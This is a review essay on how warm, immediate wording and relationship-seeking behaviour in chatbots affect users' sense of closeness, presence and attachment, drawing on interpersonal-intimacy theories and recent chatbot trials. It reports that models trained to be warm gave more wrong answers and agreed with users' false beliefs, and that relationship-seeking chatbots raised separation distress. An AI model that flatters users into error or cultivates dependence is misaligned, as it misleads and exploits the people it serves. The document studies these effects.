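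Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 58 people talk to chatbots with minimal, medium and maximal warmth. On a seven-point scale, people felt 0.60 points closer to the medium-warmth chatbot than to the minimal one, but going from medium to maximal added only another 0.16. Their ratings of how warm the chatbot was rose by 1.75 points and then by another 1.08. Past a certain point, then, people could see that a chatbot was warmer without feeling much closer to it, which a study comparing only minimal and maximal warmth would have missed.

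Other factors mattered about as much as warmth. In the same group, people who discussed relationships or their lifestyle felt 0.83 points closer to the chatbot than people who discussed biology or history. More competent answers also increased closeness. Even on personal topics, closeness averaged only 2.5 out of 7, which is unsurprising after a few short exchanges in an experiment.

A friendlier style may also help people get things done. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had 312 people use a friendly or a direct chatbot to find an embassy on a map. Satisfaction was about 6% higher with the friendly chatbot, and 76% of its users found the embassy, compared with 62% of those who used the direct one. According to the abstract, only women were more successful with the friendly chatbot, but the difference between the sexes was not statistically significant (p = 0.14),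 so men may have benefited too.

Tone alone probably didn't produce this improvement. Both chatbots gave the same route, but Derner and colleagues instructed the friendly one to repeat directions when users seemed confused and to add occasional local tips. Its users might have found the embassy more often because they got more help.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight chatbot personalities that differed in attitude, authority and reasoning, and found no significant difference in trust between them. People trusted pessimistic chatbots slightly less than optimistic ones, by 0.22 points, but did not see them as less benevolent. This shows that not every pleasant feature of wording makes a chatbot seem well-meaning, but it doesn't count against Wiener and Mehrabian, because optimism is not the same as immediacy.

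Wording can clearly make a text chatbot seem more human and more likeable, and can make users feel somewhat closer to it. How much immediacy contributes is less clear, because none of these experiments changed one of Wiener and Mehrabian's features while keeping everything else the same.

### Why the wording is not a sign of liking

The participant who felt that the chatbot cared because it said "you" made the inference that Wiener and Mehrabian would expect. This inference is reasonable between people. A friend's wording tends to become more immediate when she likes someone, usually without her planning it, so it is some evidence of how she feels.

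Suppose a woman uses immediate wording in 80% of her messages to people she likes and 40% of her messages to people she doesn't. If you think it equally likely that she does or doesn't like you, one immediate message should raise your estimate of the probability that she likes you to two thirds, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. Suppose a company has tuned a chatbot to use immediate wording in 95% of its messages, whoever the user is. The same calculation gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.95) = 0.5, which is where you started, so the message is no evidence of liking even though it may feel just as warm.

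This argument holds whether or not chatbots have feelings. Even if a chatbot liked some users and disliked others, nobody could tell which group they were in from wording that was equally warm to everyone. So the argument doesn't show that chatbots lack feelings, only that users can't learn about them from such wording.

Companies and users can set a chatbot's warmth directly. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that users could set ChatGPT's warmth to "More", "Default" or "Less", according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). A user who chooses "More" and then feels that ChatGPT has grown fonder of them is responding to a setting they chose.

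Developers can also build warmth in through training. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a language model rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style, then trained five models on the results. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the instructions they used. They asked for an inclusive "we" to build connection in the warm style, and for the removal of every "we", "us" and "together" in a contrasting cold style. The instructions add or remove immediacy with no reference to how anyone feels about the user.

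To check that the training had worked, they measured how much more probable a piece of text was after a phrase like "My friend said" than after one like "The stranger said". They could use this measure because, in human writing, people who are close use different words from people who are not. A model trained on enough human writing can learn the wording of close relationships without having a close relationship with anyone.

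People can also produce warm wording on demand, as call centre workers do, but customers generally know that the warmth is part of the job and discount it. Users of a companion chatbot may find the warmth harder to discount, because the product is presented as a friend and its wording can stay the same for years. If a chatbot adapts its warmth to the user, a change in its wording is mainly evidence about the user.

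People respond to a chatbot's wording even when they know they are talking to a machine. Vanderlyn and colleagues' chatbot introduced itself as automated, and Kadambi and colleagues told all their participants that they were talking to an AI. In both experiments, warmer wording made the chatbot seem more human.

Mistaking warm wording for goodwill can also lead people to trust bad advice. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested their models on factual and medical questions, the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness. It was 11 points when users stated a false belief, because the warm models were more likely to agree with them. Cold training caused no comparable increase, with error rates ranging from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Since the warm style combined "we" with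 empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, the results don't show which of these raised the error rate. Validation seems a more likely cause than pronouns, because a model that has learned to affirm people's feelings may also affirm their beliefs.

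## When does added closeness draw people in, and when does it push them away?

Warm wording can make a chatbot seem to care, but users might either welcome that or back away, as people do with each other. O'Connor describes a 1979 experiment by Whitcher and Fisher in which a nurse greeted patients waiting for surgery and touched some of them. The women who were touched liked the nurse more and became warmer in return, while the men who were touched liked the nurse less and drew back.

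Argyle and Dean's theory predicts the men's compensation but not the women's reciprocation. In 1970, Jourard and Friedman varied an interviewer's behavior from silent and unresponsive to close enough to touch. They expected people to say less about themselves as the interviewer came closer, but people said more, which the theory also doesn't predict.

Andersen and Andersen's *The exchange of nonverbal intimacy* (1984) reviewed six rival approaches. The four successor theories below disagree mainly about what happens between noticing someone's warmth and responding to it.

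### Four explanations of the same event

Suppose Anna has a polite, reserved colleague called Ben. One day he sits close to her, holds her gaze and asks about her family.

According to Patterson's arousal-labelling model (1976), Ben's behaviour makes Anna physically aroused, and she looks for an explanation of the feeling. She smiles back if she decides she is pleased, and looks away if she decides she is uneasy. As O'Connor explains, the idea comes from a 1962 experiment in which Schachter and Singer injected people with adrenaline and left them with someone who acted either euphoric or angry. Those who didn't know what the drug would do took on the other person's mood, while those who knew did not.

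In Cappella and Greene's discrepancy-arousal model (1982), Anna's response depends on how far Ben departs from what she expects. A moderate change in her arousal feels pleasant or neutral, and a large one feels unpleasant. As an invented example, suppose her pleasure is 4*a* − *a*², where *a* is the change in her arousal. If Ben only asks about her weekend, *a* might be 1 and her pleasure 3, so she becomes warmer. If he does everything described above, *a* might be 5 and her pleasure −5, so she retreats. Her opinion of Ben matters only because it affects what she expects of him.

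In Burgoon's expectancy violations theory, when Ben does something Anna didn't expect, she judges whether she likes it. The textbook chapter *Expectancy Violations Theory* defines "expectancy" as what people predict, not what they want. If the meaning of Ben's behaviour is unclear, Anna's response depends more on what he can offer her, such as status, ability or approval. Surprise also makes her pay more attention. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), which applies the theory to chatbots, says this extra attention is why a pleasant surprise can improve a relationship more than expected pleasant behaviour.

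Andersen's cognitive valence theory uses both arousal and judgement to explain how people respond to added closeness. A very large increase in closeness is unpleasant in itself. After a smaller increase, Anna's response depends on social norms, her own preferences and her history with Ben.

| Model | Anna becomes warmer if | Anna retreats if |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal-labelling | she labels her arousal as pleasure | she labels it as unease |
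| Discrepancy-arousal | Ben is moderately closer than she expected | he is much closer than she expected |
| Expectancy violations | she likes the behaviour, or finds it ambiguous but values Ben | she dislikes the behaviour, or finds it ambiguous and doesn't value Ben |
| Cognitive valence | her arousal is moderate and she judges the change favourably | her arousal is very high, or she judges the change unfavourably |

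Expectancy violations theory predicts that if Anna values Ben, she will probably welcome even a large increase in his warmth. But the discrepancy-arousal and cognitive valence theories predict that she will retreat if the increase is large enough, however much she likes him.

### Do people need to feel aroused first?

O'Connor doubts that arousal can explain these responses. People notice only fairly large changes in their own arousal, and signals from the body take 3 to 15 seconds to arrive, but Anna could look away from Ben at once. Anna also knows why she feels flustered, whereas Schachter and Singer's participants searched for an explanation because they didn't know what the drug was doing to them.

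Tests of Patterson's model gave mixed results. In a 1980 experiment by Coutts, Schneider and Montgomery, a confederate agreed or disagreed with participants during a task and then acted closer to them, for example by smiling more. Patterson's model predicts that people will return closeness from someone agreeable and retreat from someone disagreeable. Participants did not respond significantly to the agreeable confederate's extra closeness, but they did return the disagreeable confederate's, perhaps because she seemed to have warmed to them. *A study of the arousal model of interpersonal intimacy* (Iizuka, Mishima and Matsumoto, 1989) reports a similar test with 64 male students, which found limited support for the model.

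O'Connor designed the chair experiment described earlier to test a simpler idea, that people respond to what they think the other person means by coming closer. The confederate sat ten inches away either because the room forced him to or because he moved his own chair. Since the distance was the same, O'Connor argued that the arousal models could not explain why people would like him less in only one of these cases. On a ten-point scale, the men's liking for him averaged 6.2 at the normal distance, 6.0 when he was forced to sit close and 5.4 when he chose to. The difference was clear only among men who rated him once, after the conversation. Those who had also rated him beforehand liked him less after he moved his chair, but their final ratings did not differ significantly from the other groups'.

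The men sitting ten inches from another man tended to say they felt less aroused than the men at the normal distance, although some of them fidgeted more. Their answers are hard to reconcile with any theory in which people notice their arousal and act on it. But O'Connor suspected that men sitting that close to another man were reluctant to call themselves "aroused".

In O'Connor's experiment, the men's judgements of a confederate who sat close to them made little difference to how they behaved. They made eye contact with him about 7% of the time when the room forced him close and 5% when he had chosen to sit there, compared with 16% at the normal distance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish O'Connor's conclusion that people's judgements of each other determine whether they return closeness or retreat from it. It also couldn't show what makes people return closeness, since none of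 the groups did.

### Predictions and results

Burgoon and Hale tested expectancy violations theory in 1988 by asking people to act closer or more distant than usual with a friend and with a stranger. According to a summary, *Nonverbal Behaviors and Social Rewards*, they predicted that extra closeness would make friends more attractive and strangers less so. They found that it did not clearly raise the ratings of friends or lower those of strangers. Acting distant lowered the ratings of both.

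Two later experiments with 51 and 60 pairs varied involvement, a combination of behaviours such as gaze, leaning in and lively speech. *Nonverbal expectancy violations and conversational involvement* (1989) reports that people found a partner more attractive, credible and persuasive after an increase in involvement than after a decrease, even when the partner had little to offer. But this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the increase and how much from the decrease.

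Le Poire and Burgoon (1994), in *2 Contrasting Explanations of Involvement Violations*, compared expectancy violations theory with the discrepancy-arousal model. A medical practitioner became more or less involved with a patient, and each theory predicted whether the patient would become more or less involved in response. The predictions of expectancy violations theory apply when the patient values the practitioner.

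| Practitioner's involvement | Expectancy violations prediction | Discrepancy-arousal prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | more | less | more |
| High | more | more | more |
| Low | more | more | less |
| Very low | more | less | less |

Each theory correctly predicted two of the four cases, while a rule that people return whatever they receive would have correctly predicted all four. Larger changes in involvement also didn't consistently produce larger changes in arousal, which is a serious problem for the discrepancy-arousal model.

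People's first bodily response to a change in involvement may be attention rather than alarm. *Usefulness of differentiating arousal responses within communication theories* (Le Poire and Burgoon, 1996) reports that heart rates rose after such a change when measured every five seconds. Measurements every half-second showed a drop, which is typical of someone noticing something new.

Results with friends were less clear. *An empirical comparison of three theories of nonverbal immediacy exchange* (Andersen, Guerrero and colleagues, 1998) examined what happened when someone showed much more nonverbal closeness toward a friend of the opposite sex. Expectancy violations theory predicted a good response if the friend was rewarding, while the discrepancy-arousal and cognitive valence theories predicted discomfort and retreat. The friends returned some of the closeness and compensated for some of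 it, so no theory was fully supported. According to the textbook chapter, expectancy violations theory did better than the other two.

Burgoon herself came to think the theory could not explain the "overwhelming prevalence of reciprocity". With two former students, she developed interaction adaptation theory, which starts from what a person needs, expects and wants from an encounter. People return or move towards the other person's behaviour when it is better than this starting position, and compensate when it is worse. A desire for affection can therefore make someone welcome warmth they did not expect.

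The same person may back away from physical closeness but respond warmly to warmth. O'Connor's confederate sat ten inches away but was told to act withdrawn, so the men got closeness without friendliness. Le Poire and Burgoon's practitioner also came close, and even touched patients, but was highly involved in the conversation. According to the textbook chapter, touch is rarely ambiguous when it comes with eye contact, lively expressions and fluent speech. If this explains the difference, a text chatbot has an advantage over a stranger sitting close by, because it can be warm without invading anyone's space.

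### Romantic partners and attachment styles

Attachment style is a person's usual way of behaving in close relationships. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), a study of chatbots as companions, describes it along two dimensions. Attachment anxiety is worry about rejection, neglect or an unstable relationship. Attachment avoidance is discomfort with intimacy, dependence and emotional disclosure. People low on both are secure, those high on both are fearful, those high only on anxiety are preoccupied, and those high only on avoidance are dismissive.

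Guerrero and Burgoon (1996), in *Attachment styles and reactions to nonverbal involvement change in romantic dyads*, tested whether attachment styles change how people respond to closeness. Couples in lasting relationships had two conversations. After the first, the researchers recruited one partner to become either warmer and more involved or cooler and less involved in the second.

People of every attachment style returned a partner's extra involvement. When their partner withdrew, they showed a mixture of withdrawal and attempts to compensate. The researchers had predicted that preoccupied people would at first return extra involvement and try to make up for a loss of it, and preoccupied people showed this pattern most strongly. They had also predicted that dismissive people would retreat from extra involvement and match a partner's withdrawal, but dismissive people did not retreat from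 extra involvement. Attachment style seems to have affected how strongly people returned warmth more than whether they returned it.

A larger study, *Responses to nonverbal intimacy change in romantic dyads* (2000), looked for a point at which warmth becomes too much. It assigned 100 couples to five conditions, in which one partner's intimacy ranged from very low to very high. People returned even very high intimacy, becoming more involved, more pleasant and more intimate in what they said. When their partner became cooler, they became less pleasant and more hostile, but also tried to repair the conversation, especially if intimacy was very low.

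This is evidence against a low limit on how much closeness people who already love each other can tolerate. There may still be a limit, because one affectionate conversation is easier to tolerate than months of unrelenting affection.

### Predictions for chatbots

None of these theorists set out to explain emotional dependence. Their models can help predict whether users will welcome a warmer chatbot, but not whether they will become dependent on it.

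Users who value a chatbot can be expected to return its warmth by writing more, disclosing more or using warmer language. Some evidence supports this. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews experiments in which people disclosed more about themselves after a computer or chatbot did, though the benefits depended on whether the disclosure was relevant and appropriate. In *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory* (Burgoon, Moody and colleagues, 2016), people working with animated computer agents felt more connected to agents whose behaviour they evaluated positively. Agents that pleasantly surprised them were more attractive as working partners than any others, including humans. But unpleasant surprises were no worse than unpleasant behaviour that people had expected.

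These studies don't show whether users must value a chatbot before they return its warmth. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot help some users well and others badly, then making it warmer with half of each group. Expectancy violations theory predicts that users the chatbot had helped well will respond better to the added warmth, at least if that warmth is ambiguous. If people simply return the warmth they receive, both groups should become warmer by a similar amount.

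According to the discrepancy-arousal model, excessive or unexpected warmth should repel users. The two need separate tests, because users may expect a lot of warmth or be surprised by a little. If a chatbot's warmth is 8 out of 10, a user who expected 2 is more likely to retreat than one who expected 7, because the gap between expected and actual warmth is larger.

Some evidence suggests that context matters in this way. *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026) reports that talk aimed at building a relationship backfires when it comes from a company's AI representative, and attributes this to violated expectations and awkwardness. Participants only imagined the conversations, and someone asking about an online order has little reason to want a relationship with the representative. Users of a companion chatbot presumably expect such talk, so the result may not apply to them.

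Companion chatbots can still violate expectations in other ways. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) found that a companion chatbot with a stable persona felt more personal than one that adapted its style to the user. The paper suggests that the adaptive chatbot's changing style clashed with what users expected. If so, users disliked the chatbot's inconsistency rather than its warmth.

The discrepancy-arousal model and Argyle and Dean's theory can make different predictions when a chatbot becomes warmer gradually. If its warmth rises from 2 to 8 by one point a month and the user's expectations keep up, the gap between warmth and expectations never exceeds one point, so the discrepancy-arousal model predicts no retreat. Argyle and Dean's theory predicts that the user will retreat once warmth passes their equilibrium level, unless that level has risen too. A trial could randomly assign people to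 sudden or gradual warming and compare their responses at the same final level of warmth. Kirk and colleagues found a curved response to relationship-seeking behaviour, which could reflect a limit on how much warmth users welcome, but the curve alone can't show whether that limit depends on expectations.

Attachment style could change these responses. Going by Guerrero and Burgoon's results, anxiously attached users would probably return a chatbot's extra warmth more strongly than others. They would also try harder to restore closeness if the chatbot became cooler, perhaps by writing more often or asking whether they had done something wrong. Researchers who counted only messages might wrongly conclude that these users enjoyed the cooler version more.

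Avoidant users are harder to predict. Contrary to the original hypothesis, dismissive people did not retreat from warmth with romantic partners. Avoidant people do not necessarily keep their distance from chatbots either. In *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven students who were in romantic relationships and used ChatGPT regularly. The three who described themselves as avoidant used ChatGPT to handle feelings without exposing them to a partner. One admitted that it might become "a crutch" for avoiding vulnerability with another person.

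Seven interviews cannot establish a general pattern, and none of the students described themselves as anxiously attached. But the interviews suggest that avoidant people may welcome a chatbot because it makes no emotional demands on them. If so, they should be comfortable with a chatbot that responds sympathetically but pull away from one that says it missed them or asks to be needed. Researchers could test this by giving avoidant users two equally warm chatbots, only one of which asks for closeness in return.

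## What did social presence theory take from these ideas, and does it fit a machine?

Social presence theory is about the feeling that someone is there, and whether users welcome a chatbot's warmth may depend on that feeling. John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie proposed the theory in *The Social Psychology of Telecommunications* (1976), a book about what people lose when they talk by telephone or video link instead of meeting.

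Short and colleagues defined social presence as the "salience of the other person" during a conversation and the resulting salience of the relationship. In plain terms, it is how strongly you feel during a call that you are dealing with somebody. Kreijns, Xu and Weidlich (2021) explain in *Social Presence* that Short and colleagues measured it by asking people to rate each medium on four seven-point scales: unsociable to sociable, insensitive to sensitive, cold to warm, and impersonal to personal.

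### Why they placed presence in the medium

Short and colleagues took the idea of intimacy from Argyle and Dean and added the medium to the things that contribute to it. *Social Presence Theory and Implications for Interaction and Collaborative Learning* (Gunawardena, 1995) reports their observation that a television link makes for more intimacy than sound alone, other things being equal. In the earlier example of two colleagues, which used invented scores, physical closeness, eye contact and smiling supplied 15 of the 20 points of intimacy. A telephone call would remove all three and leave only the personal topic.

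They concluded that presence is "a quality of the medium itself", because media differ in how much they transmit of people's faces, gaze, posture, dress and voices. *Social Presence Theory* (alexcornell, 2019), a blog post about the book, quotes part of their reasoning. Eye contact can express friendship, attraction, aggression and attentiveness, so one would expect conversations to change when a medium removes it.

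They took immediacy from Wiener and Mehrabian, but it fits this conclusion less well. Gunawardena points out that a caller can choose to sound aloof or friendly on the same telephone. If immediacy adds to presence, presence depends partly on who is calling and what they say.

Rutter, one of the critics of Argyle and Dean's measurements, later developed a related account called "cuelessness". He argued that people feel more psychologically distant when they can use fewer social cues in total, whichever channel carries them, and that their conversation then becomes less personal and more focused on the task.

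Both accounts predict that plain text will feel remote. Yet most Americans who use AI companions communicate with them mainly by text, and many companion users feel emotionally connected to them.

### Text needs more time

Joseph Walther argued in 1992 that earlier researchers had judged text to be impersonal when it was only slower. A text message carries less social information than a face-to-face exchange, so strangers who write to each other take longer to get acquainted. Given enough messages, they should end up about as close as they would in person.

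Suppose two strangers become relaxed with each other once they have exchanged 60 pieces of personal information. If they exchange 20 pieces an hour in person but only 5 an hour by text, they will need three hours in person or twelve by text. An experimenter who stops after one hour will find a pair who typed much more distant than a pair who met, and may blame the medium.

Walther and Burgoon (1992), in *Relational Communication in Computer-Mediated Interaction*, tested this with 96 people in groups of three strangers. Some groups met in person and others used a text-based computer conference, and each completed three tasks over several weeks. The text groups' communication became more positive on several measures, including affection and trust, and came close to that of the groups that met in person.

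They also point out that earlier researchers comparing face-to-face and text conversations had often rated them from transcripts, which leave out frowns, bored looks and other negative signals from people who met in person. This may have made face-to-face groups look friendlier than they were, and text look colder by comparison. Brief experiments could also have made text look colder, because people who type exchange fewer messages in the same time.

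Walther's argument draws on the same theories that Short and colleagues used. Argyle and Dean's theory suggests that people who cannot smile will compensate in some other way. Walther and Burgoon list ways to do this in text, including self-disclosure, private expressions, typing "hmmm" and Wiener and Mehrabian's verbal immediacy. Short and colleagues had speculated that language might replace missing nonverbal cues, or even overcompensate for them.

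People have plenty of time with companion chatbots. Someone who chats for half an hour three times a week would reach the twelve hours in the example after eight weeks. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) reports that Walther went further in 1996, proposing that people can sometimes feel more presence by text than in person because they choose which sides of themselves to show. A companion chatbot is an extreme case, since its persona contains only what its designers, training and user have put there.

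But Walther's strangers were learning about each other. A chatbot can collect a lot of information about its user, while much of what the user learns about the chatbot may be made up, so the user's impression can become more detailed with every message without becoming more accurate.

### How good is the evidence that presence depends on perception?

Gunawardena's often-cited evidence that presence depends on how users perceive a medium is weaker than its reputation suggests. She studied graduate students who discussed distance education through an email list, beginning with three weeks of introductions. Sixty of them then rated text conferencing from 1 (most positive) to 5 (most negative). On the four scales that Short and colleagues had used, the average ratings were 2.18 for sociable, 2.80 for personal, 2.95 for warm and 3.17 for sensitive.

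The students found text sociable, but close to neutral in warmth and slightly insensitive. They did not rate any other medium, so their answers cannot show whether a telephone call or a meeting would have scored higher.

Differences between universities support her view more directly, because the students all used the same email list. The average for "warm" was 2.58 at Texas A&M and 3.33 at San Diego State. But with only 12 and 18 students, chance could explain much of this gap.

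Gunawardena also compared two groups from the University of New Mexico, 24 students from the 1992 conference and 13 from 1993. Their averages were identical to two decimal places on 15 of 17 scales, and she concedes that such agreement could mean that presence is a property of the medium. But the comparison probably contains a mistake. The reported 1992 average for "stimulating" is 2.31, which 24 whole-number ratings cannot produce, because a total of 55 gives 2.29 and 56 gives 2.33. Thirteen ratings that add up to 30 do give 2.31. Unless many of the 1992 students skipped the question, the 1993 answers seem to appear twice, in which case the comparison supports neither side.

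Walther and Burgoon's experiment is therefore the better evidence against the idea that the medium fixes presence. But their text groups still needed weeks to catch up, so it doesn't show that the medium is irrelevant.

### Can a machine be present?

Unlike a telephone, which transmits a person's cues, a chatbot produces its own. Two chatbots in identical text windows can differ greatly in warmth, so presence cannot be a property of the medium alone. Rutter's emphasis on the number of cues applies more easily to chatbots, although he too was writing about conversations between people.

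Researchers define presence in different ways, which makes it harder to say whether the theory fits a machine. Kreijns and colleagues define it as perceiving others as physically "real" persons. They also quote a definition by Biocca and colleagues that covers awareness of any sentient being, including an artificial one. Someone who finds a companion chatbot attentive but never forgets that it is software would feel little presence under the first definition but might feel a lot under the second.

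The original social presence scales don't settle whether the theory fits a machine. Kreijns and colleagues object that nobody had validated the scales and that they measured people's attitudes to a medium instead of how real the other person seemed. With a chatbot, the medium and the other party are the same thing, so a user who rates it 6 out of 7 for warmth may feel that someone kind is there, or may just be describing its prose.

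People do apply some social rules to machines. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people who had worked with a computer rated it more favourably when they gave the rating on that computer than on a different one, as if they were being polite. They didn't need to believe the computer had feelings to do this. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment in a study published in 2023 and found no such politeness towards desktop computers, so the effect may have faded as computers became familiar. Chatbots behave far more like people than those computers did, so her result may not apply to them, at least while they are new.

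Believing that a person controls a virtual character can increase the presence people feel. Oh and colleagues list 12 findings that compare characters supposedly run by a person with ones supposedly run by a computer. People felt more presence with the "human" character in six cases and about the same in the other six. In one of these experiments, everyone interacted with the same kind of computer-controlled character and only the description changed. Since no study found the opposite, knowing that a chatbot is a machine probably reduces presence somewhat, but it clearly doesn't remove it.

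### Do people keep their distance from virtual people?

Virtual reality lets researchers test Argyle and Dean's theory on figures that no person controls. In *Equilibrium revisited*, Bailenson, Blascovich and colleagues (2001) told participants that they were taking a memory test and had them walk up to and around a virtual person. Participants kept farther from this figure than from an object of similar size and shape that did not look human. Women also stayed farther away when the figure made eye contact, as the theory predicts, but men did not.

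Oh and colleagues report that eye contact raised presence in the same experiment. This means the women retreated from a figure whose gaze had made it seem more present. A cue that increases presence doesn't necessarily make people want to be closer.

In two later experiments, Bailenson, Blascovich and colleagues (2003) told some participants that a person controlled a virtual figure and others that a computer did. When the figure walked into their personal space, participants who were told a computer controlled it moved farther away. This counts against the idea that people are always more comfortable with closeness from a machine. But they may have felt freer to step away because they could not offend a computer.

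When people control the avatars, closeness seems to work much as it does in person. In *A Large-Scale Study of Proxemics and Gaze in Groups*, Miller, DeVeaux and colleagues followed 232 students who met in virtual reality for half an hour a week over eight weeks. Pairs who faced each other directly stood about 0.2 metres farther apart than pairs who faced the same way.

Over the eight weeks, the typical distance between students rose from 1.44 to 2.31 metres, and they had each other in view more often. This looks like compensation, with more gaze making up for greater distance, but standing farther back also brings more people into view. Voices mostly did not get quieter with distance, so students also had less reason to stay close. Miller and colleagues do not claim that one change caused the other.

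### What Guild found over video

A much older experiment suggests that a screen can make closeness easier. In *Distance, Gaze and the Intimacy Equilibrium Model*, Guild reports a 1976 study that remained unpublished for decades. Pairs who talked over an audio and video link liked each other more, enjoyed the experiment more, felt closer and looked at each other more than pairs who talked in person.

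Short and colleagues would have predicted less closeness over a video link. Guild found that the drawbacks of too much intimacy, especially the other person's assertiveness or dominance, were less noticeable over video, but some of its benefits were unchanged. In Argyle and Dean's terms, video seems to have weakened the urge to avoid closeness more than the urge to seek it.

The participants had never used video calls, so novelty may explain some of their enjoyment. But Guild (2023) reviewed this and 12 other studies in *Mediated Person-to-Person Communication* and still listed "paradoxical closeness" among the lasting effects of teleconferencing.

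If the result held for chatbots, users could enjoy warmth with less of the discomfort that makes people back away from each other. Their equilibrium level of closeness would be higher, so designers could not rely on users' unease to limit it. A text chatbot should make dominance even less noticeable than a video link does, since it cannot stare, interrupt or loom over anyone.

That still goes well beyond Guild's evidence, because both people on the video link were human. The 2003 experiments suggest the opposite, though they involved a figure walking into people's space, which has no equivalent in text. Researchers could test the idea by having people exchange messages with a partner who becomes steadily warmer, telling half of them that the partner is a person and half that it is a chatbot. If Guild's result also applies to chatbots, discomfort should begin later in the chatbot group.

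### Which cues make a chatbot feel present?

Oh and colleagues reviewed 233 findings from 152 studies of what raises social presence. The table shows how many findings they list on each of five cues that a chatbot or virtual companion might have.

| Change | Findings | More presence | No difference | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More personal disclosure by the other party | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
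| Voice instead of text | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 (text higher) |
| Eye contact from a virtual figure | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 (presence rose, then fell) |
| More photographic appearance | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Headset instead of desktop screen | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The evidence is most consistent for wording, though it comes from only four findings. In one of them, a high level of disclosure raised presence but a low level did not. In another, the effect depended on whom people were dealing with. People also felt more presence with a computer character whose personality matched their own.

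Voice usually helps. The one result in favour of text depended on how much people cared about the product being discussed. A voice also adds tone and pace, and a dull one may add less than a well-written message.

For figures with a body, behaviour seems to matter more than looks. Eye contact usually raised presence, while a more photographic appearance mostly made no difference. One study found that a less human-like image produced more presence than either a very human-like one or no image. In two other experiments, people felt more presence with a physical robot than with a virtual one, but less when they were not allowed to touch it. Perhaps a body raises expectations and disappoints people when it can't meet them.

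A count like this gives weak and strong studies equal weight. The studies also used different questionnaires, and Kreijns and colleagues warn that two scales named "social presence" can measure different things. Many of the findings come from conversations between people, and all of them predate today's chatbots.

The newer chatbot experiments by Vanderlyn and colleagues and by Kadambi and colleagues had broadly consistent results on wording, though how human a chatbot seems and how close people feel to it are not quite the same as presence.

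### Presence is not dependence

Social presence describes how an encounter feels. Researchers usually ask about it during or just after a single session, whereas emotional dependence concerns what happens when the chatbot is gone. Oh and colleagues describe a study in which greater presence on a shopping website went with more trust and enjoyment, and so with stronger intentions to buy. This is not evidence that the shoppers needed the website.

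Conversely, someone might be distressed at losing a chatbot that never felt like a person to them, as people can be distressed at losing a diary.

When presence and dependence occur together, loneliness could explain both. One study in the review found that lonelier people felt more presence with a robot. Lonely people may also be more likely to become dependent.

Presence might still help a bond to form. Some of Gunawardena's students were sorry when their email conference ended and wanted to continue it in a sequel they called "Eternaled". They had come to value a group they knew mostly through text. Their regret is a mild form of separation distress, but it doesn't show that they needed the group.

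## Do stronger closeness cues make users more dependent in experiments?

Gunawardena's students missed their email conference after it ended, but they weren't randomly assigned to a warmer or cooler one, so we can't tell why. Researchers have since run trials in which people talk to an assigned chatbot regularly for weeks. In the largest trial to vary closeness cues directly, stronger cues increased several signs of attachment, up to a point, but it is much less clear that they increase emotional dependence.

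### Setting the dose inside the model

The usual way to make a chatbot warmer is to instruct it to be warm, but users can undo this by asking it to behave differently. In simulations by Kirk and colleagues, asking chatbots instructed in this way to be less friendly lowered their relationship-seeking scores by about four points on a ten-point scale. Participants in a trial could therefore have undone the treatment they were assigned.

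To prevent this, Kirk and colleagues instead changed the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and modify. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues had other language models write thousands of pairs of replies, each with one reply that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. They then trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations at one layer made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding ones more likely.

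If *h* stands for the activations at that layer and *v* for the steering vector, the model continues its calculation from *h* + λ*v*, where λ is the dose. Kirk and colleagues used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A dose of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a dose of 0.5 adds half the vector. Asking the steered model to change its style moved its score only slightly, by less than 0.25 points, even at doses beyond those in the trial.

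A higher dose of the vector simultaneously increases humour, personality, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that relationship-seeking behaviour rose steadily with the dose.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic (emotional and personal matters, or UK policy) and a model that could or could not draw on their earlier chats. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, so comparisons between the two are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

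The main results compare the two positive doses with the two negative ones. Both groups therefore had an unusual chatbot, so some of the difference between them may come from the coldness of one chatbot rather than the warmth of the other.

### Attachment grew while the appeal faded

At first, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm chatbots and partly because they grew to like the cold ones more. They rated the two kinds as equally helpful throughout.

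Signs of attachment did not fade in the same way. Relationship-seeking raised separation distress, the sadness people felt when conversations ended, by 6.0 points on average. This distress also rose in every group over the month, by about 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

The table shows how the chatbot's manner and the topic of conversation affected other outcomes, again in points out of 100.

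| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with avoiding | Emotional topics compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
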